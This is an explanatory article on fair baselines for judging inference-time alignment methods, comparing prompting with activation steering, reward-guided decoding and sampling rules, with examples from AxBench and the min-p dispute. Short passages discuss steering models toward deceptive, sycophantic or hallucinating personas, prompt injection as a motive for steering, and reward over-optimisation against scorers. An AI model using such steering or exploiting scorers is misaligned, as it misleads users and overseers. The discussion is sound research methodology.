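# Fair baselines for judging inference-time alignment gains

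## What an inference-time gain is and what can imitate it

Inference-time alignment changes how a trained language model behaves while it answers, without changing its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Researchers use it to make models more helpful, more honest or less harmful. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, trains the model further on new examples, which requires data, hardware and access to the weights. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists lower cost and less damage to the model's existing knowledge among the advantages of leaving the weights unchanged. Some of the methods also work on commercial models whose weights only the company can access.

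Papers on inference-time methods normally report a gain, meaning that the model scored higher with the method under test (the intervention) than the baseline did. A gain is the difference between these two scores, so a weak baseline can make an intervention that does very little look good. Extra computation, careful tuning and longer answers can also raise a score. Where these factors enter depends on how a model produces text.

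### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks the token to add to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens.

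*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of a token as proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the token's score and τ is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as τ approaches 0, and at τ = 1 it uses the model's unaltered probabilities.

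Greedy decoding is a convenient baseline because it involves no random draw, but it is not neutral. Taking the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable answer overall, and Welleck and colleagues note that greedy decoding can fall into repetitive loops. An intervention that happens to sample at temperature 0.8 might therefore beat a greedy baseline on long, open-ended answers only because it samples.

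### The main families of intervention

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, sort inference-time methods into prompting, changes to the model's internal state, and changes to decoding. Pan and colleagues add a later stage, in which a method filters or rewrites finished answers. Some papers, such as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), use the term only for changes to decoding, which researchers often treat as a search for outputs with a high reward. This narrower usage makes it easy to forget that prompting is also a competing method.

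Prompting is the simplest intervention because it consists only of text. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message, such as a request to admit uncertainty. Worked examples are sample questions with good answers for the model to imitate. Pan and colleagues describe URIAL, a method that uses one system prompt and three worked examples. They report that it brought models that had only been pretrained to roughly the level of fine-tuned ones.

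Activation steering changes a model's activations, the list of numbers that each layer produces for every token. It replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a vector that represents a behaviour and α sets how strongly it is applied. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studies a common method called contrastive activation addition. This method takes matched pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite, and averages the difference between their activations to get v. The researcher has to choose the layer and α, and the results depend heavily on both.

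Contrastive decoding subtracts the token scores of a deliberately worsened run from those of the normal run. Wang and colleagues write the adjusted score as z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ comes from the normal run and z⁻ from the worsened one. The worsened run may come from a weaker model, a disturbed instruction or an earlier layer of the same network. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and scores "Sydney" at 2.2 and "Canberra" at 2.0, while the worsened run scores them at 2.2 and 1.0. With α = 1, "Sydney" stays at 2.2 because both runs score it the same, and "Canberra" rises to 3.0 because the worsened run scores it lower, so the correct token now has the higher score.

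Reward-guided decoding uses a second model, called a reward model, to give responses numerical scores. The reward model learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labelled. The standard training method is the Bradley–Terry loss, as Wu (2025) explains in *Sailing by the Stars*. It treats the probability that response A beats response B as 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r is the reward, and training raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. During generation, reward-guided decoding adds a multiple of the reward to the scores of the leading candidate tokens, or uses the reward to choose between longer blocks of text. Some versions are slow because the reward model has to score every candidate at every step.

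Best-of-N samples N complete responses without changing the decoding rule, rates them with a scorer, and keeps the one with the highest rating. With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and the compute needed for generation rises in proportion to N. When the scorer is a reward model, it only approximates what people want, so a large N also gives the method more chances to find a response that scores well without being good. Welleck and colleagues call this reward over-optimisation. Self-consistency, a related method, samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. It needs no scorer, but it only suits questions whose final answers can be matched with each other.

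In self-revision, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a new version, sometimes over several rounds. Wu cites studies that cast doubt on whether general-purpose models can find their own mistakes without outside feedback. Every round also uses more tokens, so an improvement after revision may come partly from the extra computation.

### Judge models and win rates

Researchers can mark multiple-choice answers against a key. For open-ended answers, they often use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares responses. Wu classes judge models as "generative reward models" because they write out an assessment, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number. For evaluation, a scorer's role in the experiment matters more than its type. Researchers can use a scorer within the intervention to help choose the answer, or outside it to measure the result. If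 they use the same scorer for both, the measurement is no longer independent.

The usual summary of a judge's comparisons is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one system's response to another's, with ties counting as half. A system compared with itself scores 50%, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, and swapping the two sides turns 60% into 40%. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference between responses, so a system can reach 60% through many trivial improvements or a smaller number of important ones.

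### Two claims that need different baselines

In an invented example, a team gives a chat model a system prompt that asks for thorough, careful answers. The model samples eight responses to each of 500 test prompts at temperature 0.8, and a reward model picks one. The baseline is the same model with greedy decoding and no system prompt. The judge prefers the new answers on 280 prompts and the old ones on 180, with 40 ties, so the win rate is (280 + 20)/500, or 60%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is about two percentage points. The team announces that selection by reward model improves alignment.

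The two sides of this comparison differ in system prompt, temperature, the number of responses they generate and the use of a selection step, and probably also in answer length. The 60% reflects all of these differences together, and the team could be using it to support either of two claims.

One claim is practical: "This package serves users better." The right baseline for it is the best alternative users could have had at the same cost, whichever ingredient produced the gain. Anyone who wants thorough answers can ask for them, and anyone willing to pay for eight responses could spend the same money on a larger model. Greedy decoding with no system prompt is a poor baseline for this claim because few developers would seriously consider using it.

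The other claim is that the mechanism causes the improvement. The right baseline for this claim is the same procedure with only the mechanism disabled. The team would keep the system prompt, the temperature and the eight samples, but choose among the samples at random instead of with the reward model. If the randomly chosen answers also won about 60% of comparisons with the original baseline, the reward model would have contributed almost nothing.

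Either claim can hold without the other. Raj compared steering vectors with vectors of the same size made from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors raised the probability of the target answers by about 12 percentage points on average, and the shuffled ones had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction of the vector matters, but it doesn't show whether a user would do better to write an instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included both a scrambled-label control and a prompting baseline. On the two Gemma models tested, no steering method produced more of the target behaviour than the prompt without causing more side effects.

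The method in *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes in token scores from a small, safety-trained helper model and selects among candidate continuations. Replacing the helper with a version that had no safety training lowered refusal rates on harmful requests considerably, but 25 to 52 percentage points of the gain remained. A developer who just wants more refusals may be satisfied with the combined method, but a researcher would be wrong to credit the entire gain to the helper's safety training.

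### Rival explanations for a higher score

The table below lists the main rival explanations for a reported gain, each with the comparison that would expose it.

| Rival explanation | How it raises the score | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt would do as well | The model already produces the behaviour on request | The same model with a plain instruction to behave that way (the plain-prompting control) |
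| More tuning | The researchers try many settings for the intervention and one for the baseline | An equal number of trials for both, with final scores on fresh prompts |
| More compute | Extra samples, tokens or model calls improve answers by themselves | A baseline that spends the same measured cost (compute matching) |
| A side effect of the procedure | Resampling, reranking or any disturbance of the model shifts its answers | The same procedure with an uninformative ingredient in place of the active one (a placebo control) |
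| Style that judges like | Longer or more heavily formatted answers win regardless of content | A baseline with the same length and format, or a length-controlled win rate |
| A scoring rule that rewards caution | Refusals and "I don't know" count as successes | A baseline that declines equally often, with separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers |
| The optimised score reported as the result | The search exploits the scorer's own errors | The same answers under an evaluator that took no part in producing them |

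Several of these can operate at once. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. That increase is larger than the invented team's gain, and it came from a one-sentence prompt and a judge that favors longer answers.

A scoring rule can unintentionally reward caution. If an honesty score is the share of responses that contain no false statement, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question scores 100%. An intervention that makes a model more hesitant will then look like one that makes it more truthful. Such a score is hard to interpret without the abstention rate, which is the share of questions the model declines to answer.

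In safety work, the same classifier often supplies both the optimisation target and the reported score. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the numerical representation of a prompt until a moderation service rates the model's response below 0.1 for harm, then report ratings from the same service. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of adversarial prompts that drew a flagged response fell from 218 out of 2,000 to zero. This shows that the search reached its target, but it is weaker evidence that the responses became harmless, because no second evaluator checked them. The comparison with rival defences also did not include a plain safety prompt.

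Suppose the team in our invented case now runs the missing comparisons. The full package wins 53% of the time against a single greedy answer from the same model with the same system prompt. It wins 54% of the time against a random choice from the eight samples, but the selected answers are longer, and the length-controlled win rate is 51%. With 500 prompts, 51% is indistinguishable from no effect. The original 60% was a correct measurement, but most of the gain came from the system prompt. A developer could get that part of the gain with about an eighth of the generation compute and no reward model.

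## The plain-prompting control

In the invented case, a system prompt produced most of the gain the team had credited to its reward model. A plain-prompting control would have revealed this early. For this control, the researcher prompts the same model for the behaviour the intervention should produce, then scores the answers the same way as the intervention's.

Developers have already trained most chat models to follow instructions, so prompting a model for the desired behavior is a strong baseline. It also needs no training data and no access to weights or activations. An intervention that doesn't outperform it has little practical use unless it offers something else, such as resistance to users who try to override the instruction.

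### Building the control

Suppose a team has a steering vector that makes a chat model ask for clarification when a user's message is ambiguous. The team tests it on 400 ambiguous messages and on 400 clear ones, where asking would waste the user's time. The table shows invented results for seven conditions.

| What the model receives besides the user's message | Asks when the message is ambiguous | Asks when the message is clear |
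|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 3% |
| Neutral text as long as the careful prompt | 24% | 4% |
| A one-line instruction to ask when unsure | 52% | 12% |
| A careful system prompt | 61% | 7% |
| The careful prompt and three worked examples | 68% | 6% |
| The steering vector | 58% | 19% |
| The steering vector and the careful prompt | 70% | 21% |

Running the model with nothing added measures its default behaviour. Researchers should do this even when they mainly care about prompting, because a prompt can make a model worse. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with activation steering on three small open models. Two of the three scored slightly lower on 280 mathematics problems with the prompt than without it. Qwen3-8B fell from 81.4% to 79.3%, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. These gaps are only six or seven problems and could be chance, but they give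 no reason to assume that the prompt helped.

A one-line instruction shows what an ordinary user could get with almost no effort. In the invented results, the instruction improves on the default by 32 percentage points and the vector by 38, so the model could already do most of what the vector makes it do.

A careful system prompt represents what a competent developer would deploy. It defines the behaviour, explains when it doesn't apply and describes the form the answer should take. The team should write it using separate practice messages and fix the wording before the final test. Here the careful prompt scores three points above the vector on ambiguous messages, which could be chance. It also triggers far fewer needless questions on clear messages, a difference that chance can't explain.

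Worked examples demonstrate the behaviour, and they matter most for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Given a one-line request, a base model may continue the text instead of answering. Since URIAL did so well with just three worked examples, a new method for aligning base models at inference time should have to beat a similar prompt, because beating the base model's raw output is much weaker evidence.

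Adding the vector to the careful prompt tests whether the combination scores higher than the prompt alone. If it didn't, the vector would be redundant for anyone who already uses the prompt. In the table, the vector adds nine points on ambiguous messages, but the model now asks needless questions about a fifth of the clear ones. Three worked examples give almost the same benefit without that problem.

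The team could truthfully write from the same data that its vector nearly triples the rate of clarifying questions, that it beats prompting, or that it loses to prompting. Readers can judge such a claim only if they know which prompt the team used.

### The neutral prompt

Any added text can change a model's answers, whatever the text says. It may replace a default system prompt, shift the tone of the conversation or make the answers longer. A neutral prompt separates these effects from the effect of the request.

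The neutral text should match the real prompt in token count, position and formatting, but it should not mention the behaviour. For the clarification prompt, it could be a dry paragraph about how a library shelves its books. "You are a helpful assistant" is unsuitable because a helpful assistant might well ask for clarification. For worked examples, the neutral version can use exchanges of the same length from a task where the behaviour can't arise, such as simple arithmetic.

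In the table, the careful prompt raises the rate of clarifying questions from 20% to 61%. Neutral text raises it to 24%, so 4 of the 41 points come from adding text and 37 from the request. The team should average over several neutral texts, because any single one may have an unusual effect. Irrelevant text can also distract a model and lower its score, in which case the request's effect is larger than the raw gain.

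The control is most useful when many things could change the score. A neutral prompt would help show whether the two models in the mathematics test did worse because of what the prompt asked for or because of the extra text. The control matters less when the target is very specific, since a paragraph about library shelves is unlikely to make a model mention baseball.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tests prompting and activation steering on the same large benchmark. It uses the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, small open models from Google with roughly 2 and 9 billion weights. The task is to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers drew 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with descriptions such as "References to rental services and associated equipment".

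Three of the steering methods need an introduction:

- Difference-in-means works like contrastive activation addition, except that the texts with and without the concept don't come in matched pairs.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction that researchers can add to the activations.
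- ReFT-r1, which the researchers introduced with the benchmark, uses labelled examples to learn one direction that both detects the concept and makes the model more likely to write about it.

They also tested LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Methods that needed training data had up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The prompt told the Gemma model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. The researchers put this prompt before the instruction and did not change the model's activations.

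A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how closely it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. A single zero makes the score zero, so 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by filling fluent text with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

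In one published example, the instruction is to explain natural selection and the concept is "positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compared evolution to an artist at work and received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. With a sparse autoencoder feature added, the model reviewed natural selection as if it were a successful event with happy attendees. It received ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

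The table shows the mean scores, out of a possible 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

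Prompting doesn't act on a particular layer, but its scores differ between layers of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model at layer 10. The gap was wider on the larger model, where the steering scores barely changed but the prompting score rose by about half, probably because larger models follow instructions better.

Steering also had the advantage of tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. Prompting used one prompt per concept and had no strength to tune. Tuning only one method usually makes that method look better than it is, so this imbalance can't explain why steering lost.

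The result has limits. Asking a model to mention rental equipment in an answer about something else is an odd task, and success at it may not predict success at making a model honest or careful. The prompting baseline was also better than a one-line request. The model that wrote the prompts could include examples, and the prompt for positive sentiments is a full paragraph with suggestions for questions about the weather and work. AxBench therefore shows that a well-written prompt beats these steering methods, but it doesn't show whether a casual request would.

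### How much the wording matters

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt in their comparison of 23 methods. For one kind, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts using AxBench's procedure. The other was a fixed sentence telling the model to include content related to the concept even if it made no sense. They used the same three ratings as AxBench and reported changes from the untouched model.

Better wording produced more of the wanted behaviour and harmed the rest of the answer less. On 50 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, the prompts written by DeepSeek raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the relevance rating by 0.11, while the fixed sentence raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered the relevance rating by 0.30.

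This difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion. Of the nine activation steering methods Yang and colleagues list for this test, six raised the concept rating more than the fixed sentence did. Only three raised it more than the longer prompts did, and all three lowered relevance by at least 0.42. A researcher using only the fixed sentence as a baseline could have reported that most steering methods beat prompting.

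One prompt is a poor sample of what prompting can do. For a fairer control, researchers can collect several prompts from different writers, report the spread of the prompts' scores, and use the one that scores best on practice questions in the test. They should also state how many drafts each writer made, because an unlimited search for wording would bias the comparison against the intervention.

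### Replies from steering research

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because the features were poorly labeled. Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged this possibility. Their concept descriptions came from a language model's automatic guesses at what each feature represents, and when a guess is wrong, the researcher adds a direction for a different concept.

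Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They labeled each feature with the tag it matched, such as "baseball". They dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tried 20 strengths for each. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, or roughly three times the original sparse autoencoder result, but prompting on the same labels still scored higher.

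Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than most AxBench descriptions, and the prompting scores rose with the new labels too, but the LoRA score comes from the old concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating almost closed. Their procedure also starts from features that steer well and then names them, whereas a developer starts with a behaviour and needs a feature for it, which may not exist.

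They also state that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose one for each feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen add that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, since developers trained the model to follow instructions but not to respond to edited activations. This complaint is reasonable if the question is what a feature represents, but weak if the question is which method to deploy, because users already benefit from that training. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting matters for most applications, and they call feature steering a form of "controlled damage".

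Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) tried instead to learn from prompting. They ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to isolate the prompt's effect. This effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies equal strength at every token.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, varies the steering strength from token to token. It replaces the activation h with h + α·λ(h)·v, where v is a learned direction, α sets the overall strength and λ(h) sets the strength for the current token. They compute λ(h) as max(0, w·h + b), with w and b learned from examples, so the method doesn't steer a token when w·h + b is negative. The most successful version acts on every layer and is trained to match the activations that a prompt produces. For the persona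 tests, the training set contained only responses where the prompt had worked.

This version scored 0.871 on AxBench's layer-20 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 against 1.075 for Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte also used it to give models an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona, setting its strength so that the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. It scored 83.9 out of 100 for the trait on Qwen2.5-7B, against 71.6 for prompting, but led by a point or less on two Llama models.

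The AxBench lead came from stronger expression of the concept, and on the smaller model the answers became less relevant. When Yang and colleagues retested the method on Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept rating by 1.31, more than any other method in their comparison of the two prompts. It also lowered relevance by 0.48, over four times the loss from the longer prompts.

Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat the prompt without more side effects. This finding rests on an average of eleven measures, including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. To check that the result didn't depend on weighting them equally, they tried a million random sets of weights. Prompting stayed unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them when every set of weights was equally likely, and in 89% to 92% when a few measures carried most of the weight.

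Prompt Steering Replacement also depends partly on prompting, because it learns to copy the activations that a prompt produces. If no prompt works, it has nothing to copy. The method is evidence that steering can reproduce and sometimes strengthen a prompt's effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte got weaker results on instructions about format, which a program can check. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Results on three smaller models were closer, and steering did better on two of them. Some instructions include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for "write in sections" can't specify that number. When the researchers removed these instructions, one version of their method beat prompting on three of the four models.

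They also combined steering with the prompt, which produced large gains. Adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by about two points on Phi-3-mini and hardly changed on Gemma-2-9B. A developer who already has a good prompt would learn more from this comparison than from one between steering alone and the prompt alone.

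### Results for different behaviours

The choice of behaviour also affects the result. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompting baseline was a single line, "You are" followed by a description. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. The results fit this explanation, but they steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better for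 public figures.

The lead on personality traits is weak evidence that steering gives better control. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while the two prompted models, Llama and GPT-4.1, averaged around 80 and 88. A model can show strong extraversion without answering the question, and AxBench's harmonic mean would have penalised this heavily. A better prompt than the one-line baseline might also have closed the three-point gap.

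Cai and colleagues found that prompting had its clearest advantage on simple rules about form: write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" Prompted models followed these rules 90% to 96% of the time on average, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering method for each model. No steering method produced the exact ending.

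In long conversations that required the model to use software tools, however, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, though every score was low. Out of 600 conversations, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 63 with steering and 57 with prompting, Llama 3.1 8B in 42 and 28, and Gemma-2-9B in 7 and 6. The researchers also picked the best of several steering methods after seeing the results, but tested only one prompt. Apart from the Llama result, these differences are too small to show that steering is better.

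They also tested whether each method could shorten a model's reasoning. The prompt cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 41.5%, and accuracy fell from 80.6% to 77.0%. Steering cut it by at most 3.2% and left accuracy about the same. If the researchers had reported only accuracy, steering would have looked like the better method, even though it barely shortened the reasoning.

### When prompting is the wrong yardstick

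A claim about a mechanism, such as Raj's finding that the direction of a steering vector matters, doesn't depend on the vector outperforming a prompt. If a one-sentence prompt worked better, that would limit the vector's practical value but wouldn't refute the claim.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in existing text. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Difference-in-means scored 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 from asking a language model to rate the text. But at steering, difference-in-means scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. A direction can therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it controls the model poorly.

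Researchers may also want to explain prompting itself. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely their method reproduced the activations that a prompt for sycophancy causes in Llama-3.2-3B. From layer 10 onwards, the method matched the prompt's activations more closely than different prompts for the same trait matched each other. This result describes what happens inside the model when it reads an instruction, and it would hold even if the method steered no better than the prompt.

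Security claims need a prompting baseline that is tested under attack. A user, or a web page that the model reads, can contain an instruction that contradicts the developer's. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this weakness, known as prompt injection, as one motive for steering. Steering edits the model's activations, not its text, so a user can't simply tell the model to ignore the edit, although the right message might still counteract its effect. Ordinary test questions don't measure this resistance because they don't try to override the developer's instruction. The researcher should try the same attacks on the prompted model and the steered model and compare how much of the intended behaviour remains in each.

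Some developers need to adjust how strongly a model shows a behaviour. They can gradually raise the strength of a steering vector, but a prompt has no exact equivalent. Yang and colleagues see this as a remaining advantage of steering, since the strongest steering methods reached levels of the target concept that their prompts did not. For this use, researchers should compare methods across a range of settings, with prompts that ask for a little, some or a lot of the behaviour, and plot the side effects at each level.

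Prompting can also underestimate what a model might do if developers have trained it to refuse. Bas and Novak found that steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting. This gives a developer who wants good behaviour no reason to use steering, but it matters to a safety team that wants to know how easily someone with access to the activations could make the model invent facts. The team would have underestimated that risk from the prompted score alone.

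## Giving every method the same tuning and reporting the uncertainty

A prompt's score depends partly on how many drafts its writer tried. The same is true of steering strengths, temperatures and any other setting that researchers can adjust. Extra trials can find a setting that really is better, but they also make it more likely that an ordinary setting will look better by chance.

### Why the best of many settings looks good

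Suppose a team compares a steering vector with a baseline on 400 prompts, and the vector has no effect on quality. Its true win rate is 50%, but the measured rate will usually be a little higher or lower, because it depends on which prompts the team used and which answers the model sampled. The standard error, the typical size of this random difference, is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points.

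The team then tries ten steering strengths, none of which has any effect, and reports the highest win rate. If the ten random errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The team can therefore expect to report a win rate of about 53.8%, an apparent gain of 3.8 points.

| Settings tried | Expected best, in standard errors above the true value | Spurious gain, in percentage points |
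|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3 |

In practice the effect is smaller, because settings tested on the same prompts have correlated errors. If the 400 prompts happen to suit the vector, they raise its win rate at every strength, and choosing the highest adds nothing to this shared error. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the spurious gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten settings, it falls to 2.7 points at ρ = 0.5 and to 1.2 points at ρ = 0.9. Neighbouring steering strengths often produce nearly identical answers, so their errors are highly correlated. If the settings were ten differently worded prompts, their errors would probably be less correlated.

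### Tuning every method fairly

A separate tuning set removes this bias. Before the experiment starts, the team splits its prompts into a tuning set and a test set. It chooses a setting on the tuning prompts and scores that setting once on the test prompts, so chance gains from tuning don't carry over to the final score. AxBench chose its steering strengths this way, although with only five instructions for tuning. If the team tries more settings after a disappointing final score, the test prompts have become tuning prompts and the team needs new test prompts.

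A method that gets 100 trials will often end up with a better setting than a baseline that gets one, and testing on fresh prompts won't remove this advantage. Each method should therefore have the same search budget. The team should count everything it tried, including prompt drafts, layers, temperatures and informal experiments before the official search. The search ranges matter too, since ten trials help little if nine of them test settings that no competent user would choose.

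Researchers often give the baseline a default setting from earlier work and call the comparison fair because others have already tuned that setting. This is reasonable when the model, task and temperature are similar to those in the earlier work. Otherwise, only the intervention has been tuned for the new conditions.

A single budget can still be arbitrary, so a good report plots the best score against the number of settings tried. Suppose the team has scored M settings and sorted the scores from lowest to highest as s₁ to s_M. If it picked N of these settings at random, allowing repeats, the expected best score would be the sum of sᵢ × [(i/M)^N − ((i − 1)/M)^N] over all M settings. With four scores of 40, 50, 52 and 60, this gives 50.5 for one pick, 54.4 for two and 57.3 for four. A baseline that scores 54 at every setting would be better with one trial, about equal with two and worse with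 four.

### The min-p dispute

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed a decoding rule called min-p sampling. The rule is meant to improve the quality and variety of writing, not honesty or safety, but the dispute over it is a detailed example of how tuning and reporting can affect a comparison.

High temperatures make a model's answers more varied but also make nonsensical tokens more likely. Truncation rules reduce that risk by discarding unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

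In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cut-off at 8% and keeps only the first. If the distribution were flatter and the top token had a probability of 20%, the cut-off would drop to 2% and min-p could keep more tokens.

The paper concluded that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. It was the 18th highest-scoring submission at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, 2025) describes a re-examination that began after a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to suspect that selective reporting could make any sampler look like the best.

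### The human ratings

In the original human study, 54 participants rated stories for quality and diversity from 1 to 10. They saw three stories from each sampler at each of three temperatures, with either light or heavy truncation. The paper gave results only for min-p and top-p. Schaeffer found that the public data also contained ratings for basic sampling, which discards no tokens. Nguyen and colleagues added these ratings to the paper after peer review ended.

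The missing baseline, basic sampling, outscored min-p at temperature 1 in the heavy-truncation condition, with 7.55 for quality and 7.08 for diversity against min-p's 7.06 and 5.83. Top-p scored only 5.96 and 2.40, but its p was 0.1, which usually leaves a single token to choose from, so three stories written with it will be very similar.

Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the conditions into one statistical test, so the poor top-p setting helped min-p win overall. Schaeffer's team ran 12 separate tests on the light-truncation condition, which Nguyen had recommended as more relevant. The tests covered every combination of two measures, three temperatures and two rival samplers.

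If the samplers are equally good, 12 independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons before correction and in 1 after it. At the 1% threshold, it was significantly better in 2 before correction and in none after it.

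The claim that min-p is consistently better needs stronger evidence, because every comparison has to support it. The suitable test is therefore based on the largest p-value among the 12 comparisons, which was 0.378, far from significant.

These tests don't prove that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.74 points, which is compatible with a small advantage. But every participant read the same three stories for a given condition, so one unusually good story could have raised all the ratings for that condition. The tests measure how much participants differ, so they provide little evidence about how another three stories would have scored.

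Participants also said which samplers they liked. By Schaeffer's count, more named basic sampling than min-p, and only slightly more named min-p than top-p.

### The benchmark and judge scores

Schaeffer's team then compared the samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, allowing each sampler the same number of settings to try. They ran 18 models with four samplers and 31 temperatures, using three random seeds for each combination, which took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. For each budget from 1 to 100 settings, they drew that many settings at random, recorded the best score and averaged it over 150 repeats. The sampler made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

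Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on two Gemma 2 models. Both sweeps used the same questions to choose settings and to score them, so the best scores are somewhat too high, but equal tuning budgets give every sampler a similar chance to benefit from this.

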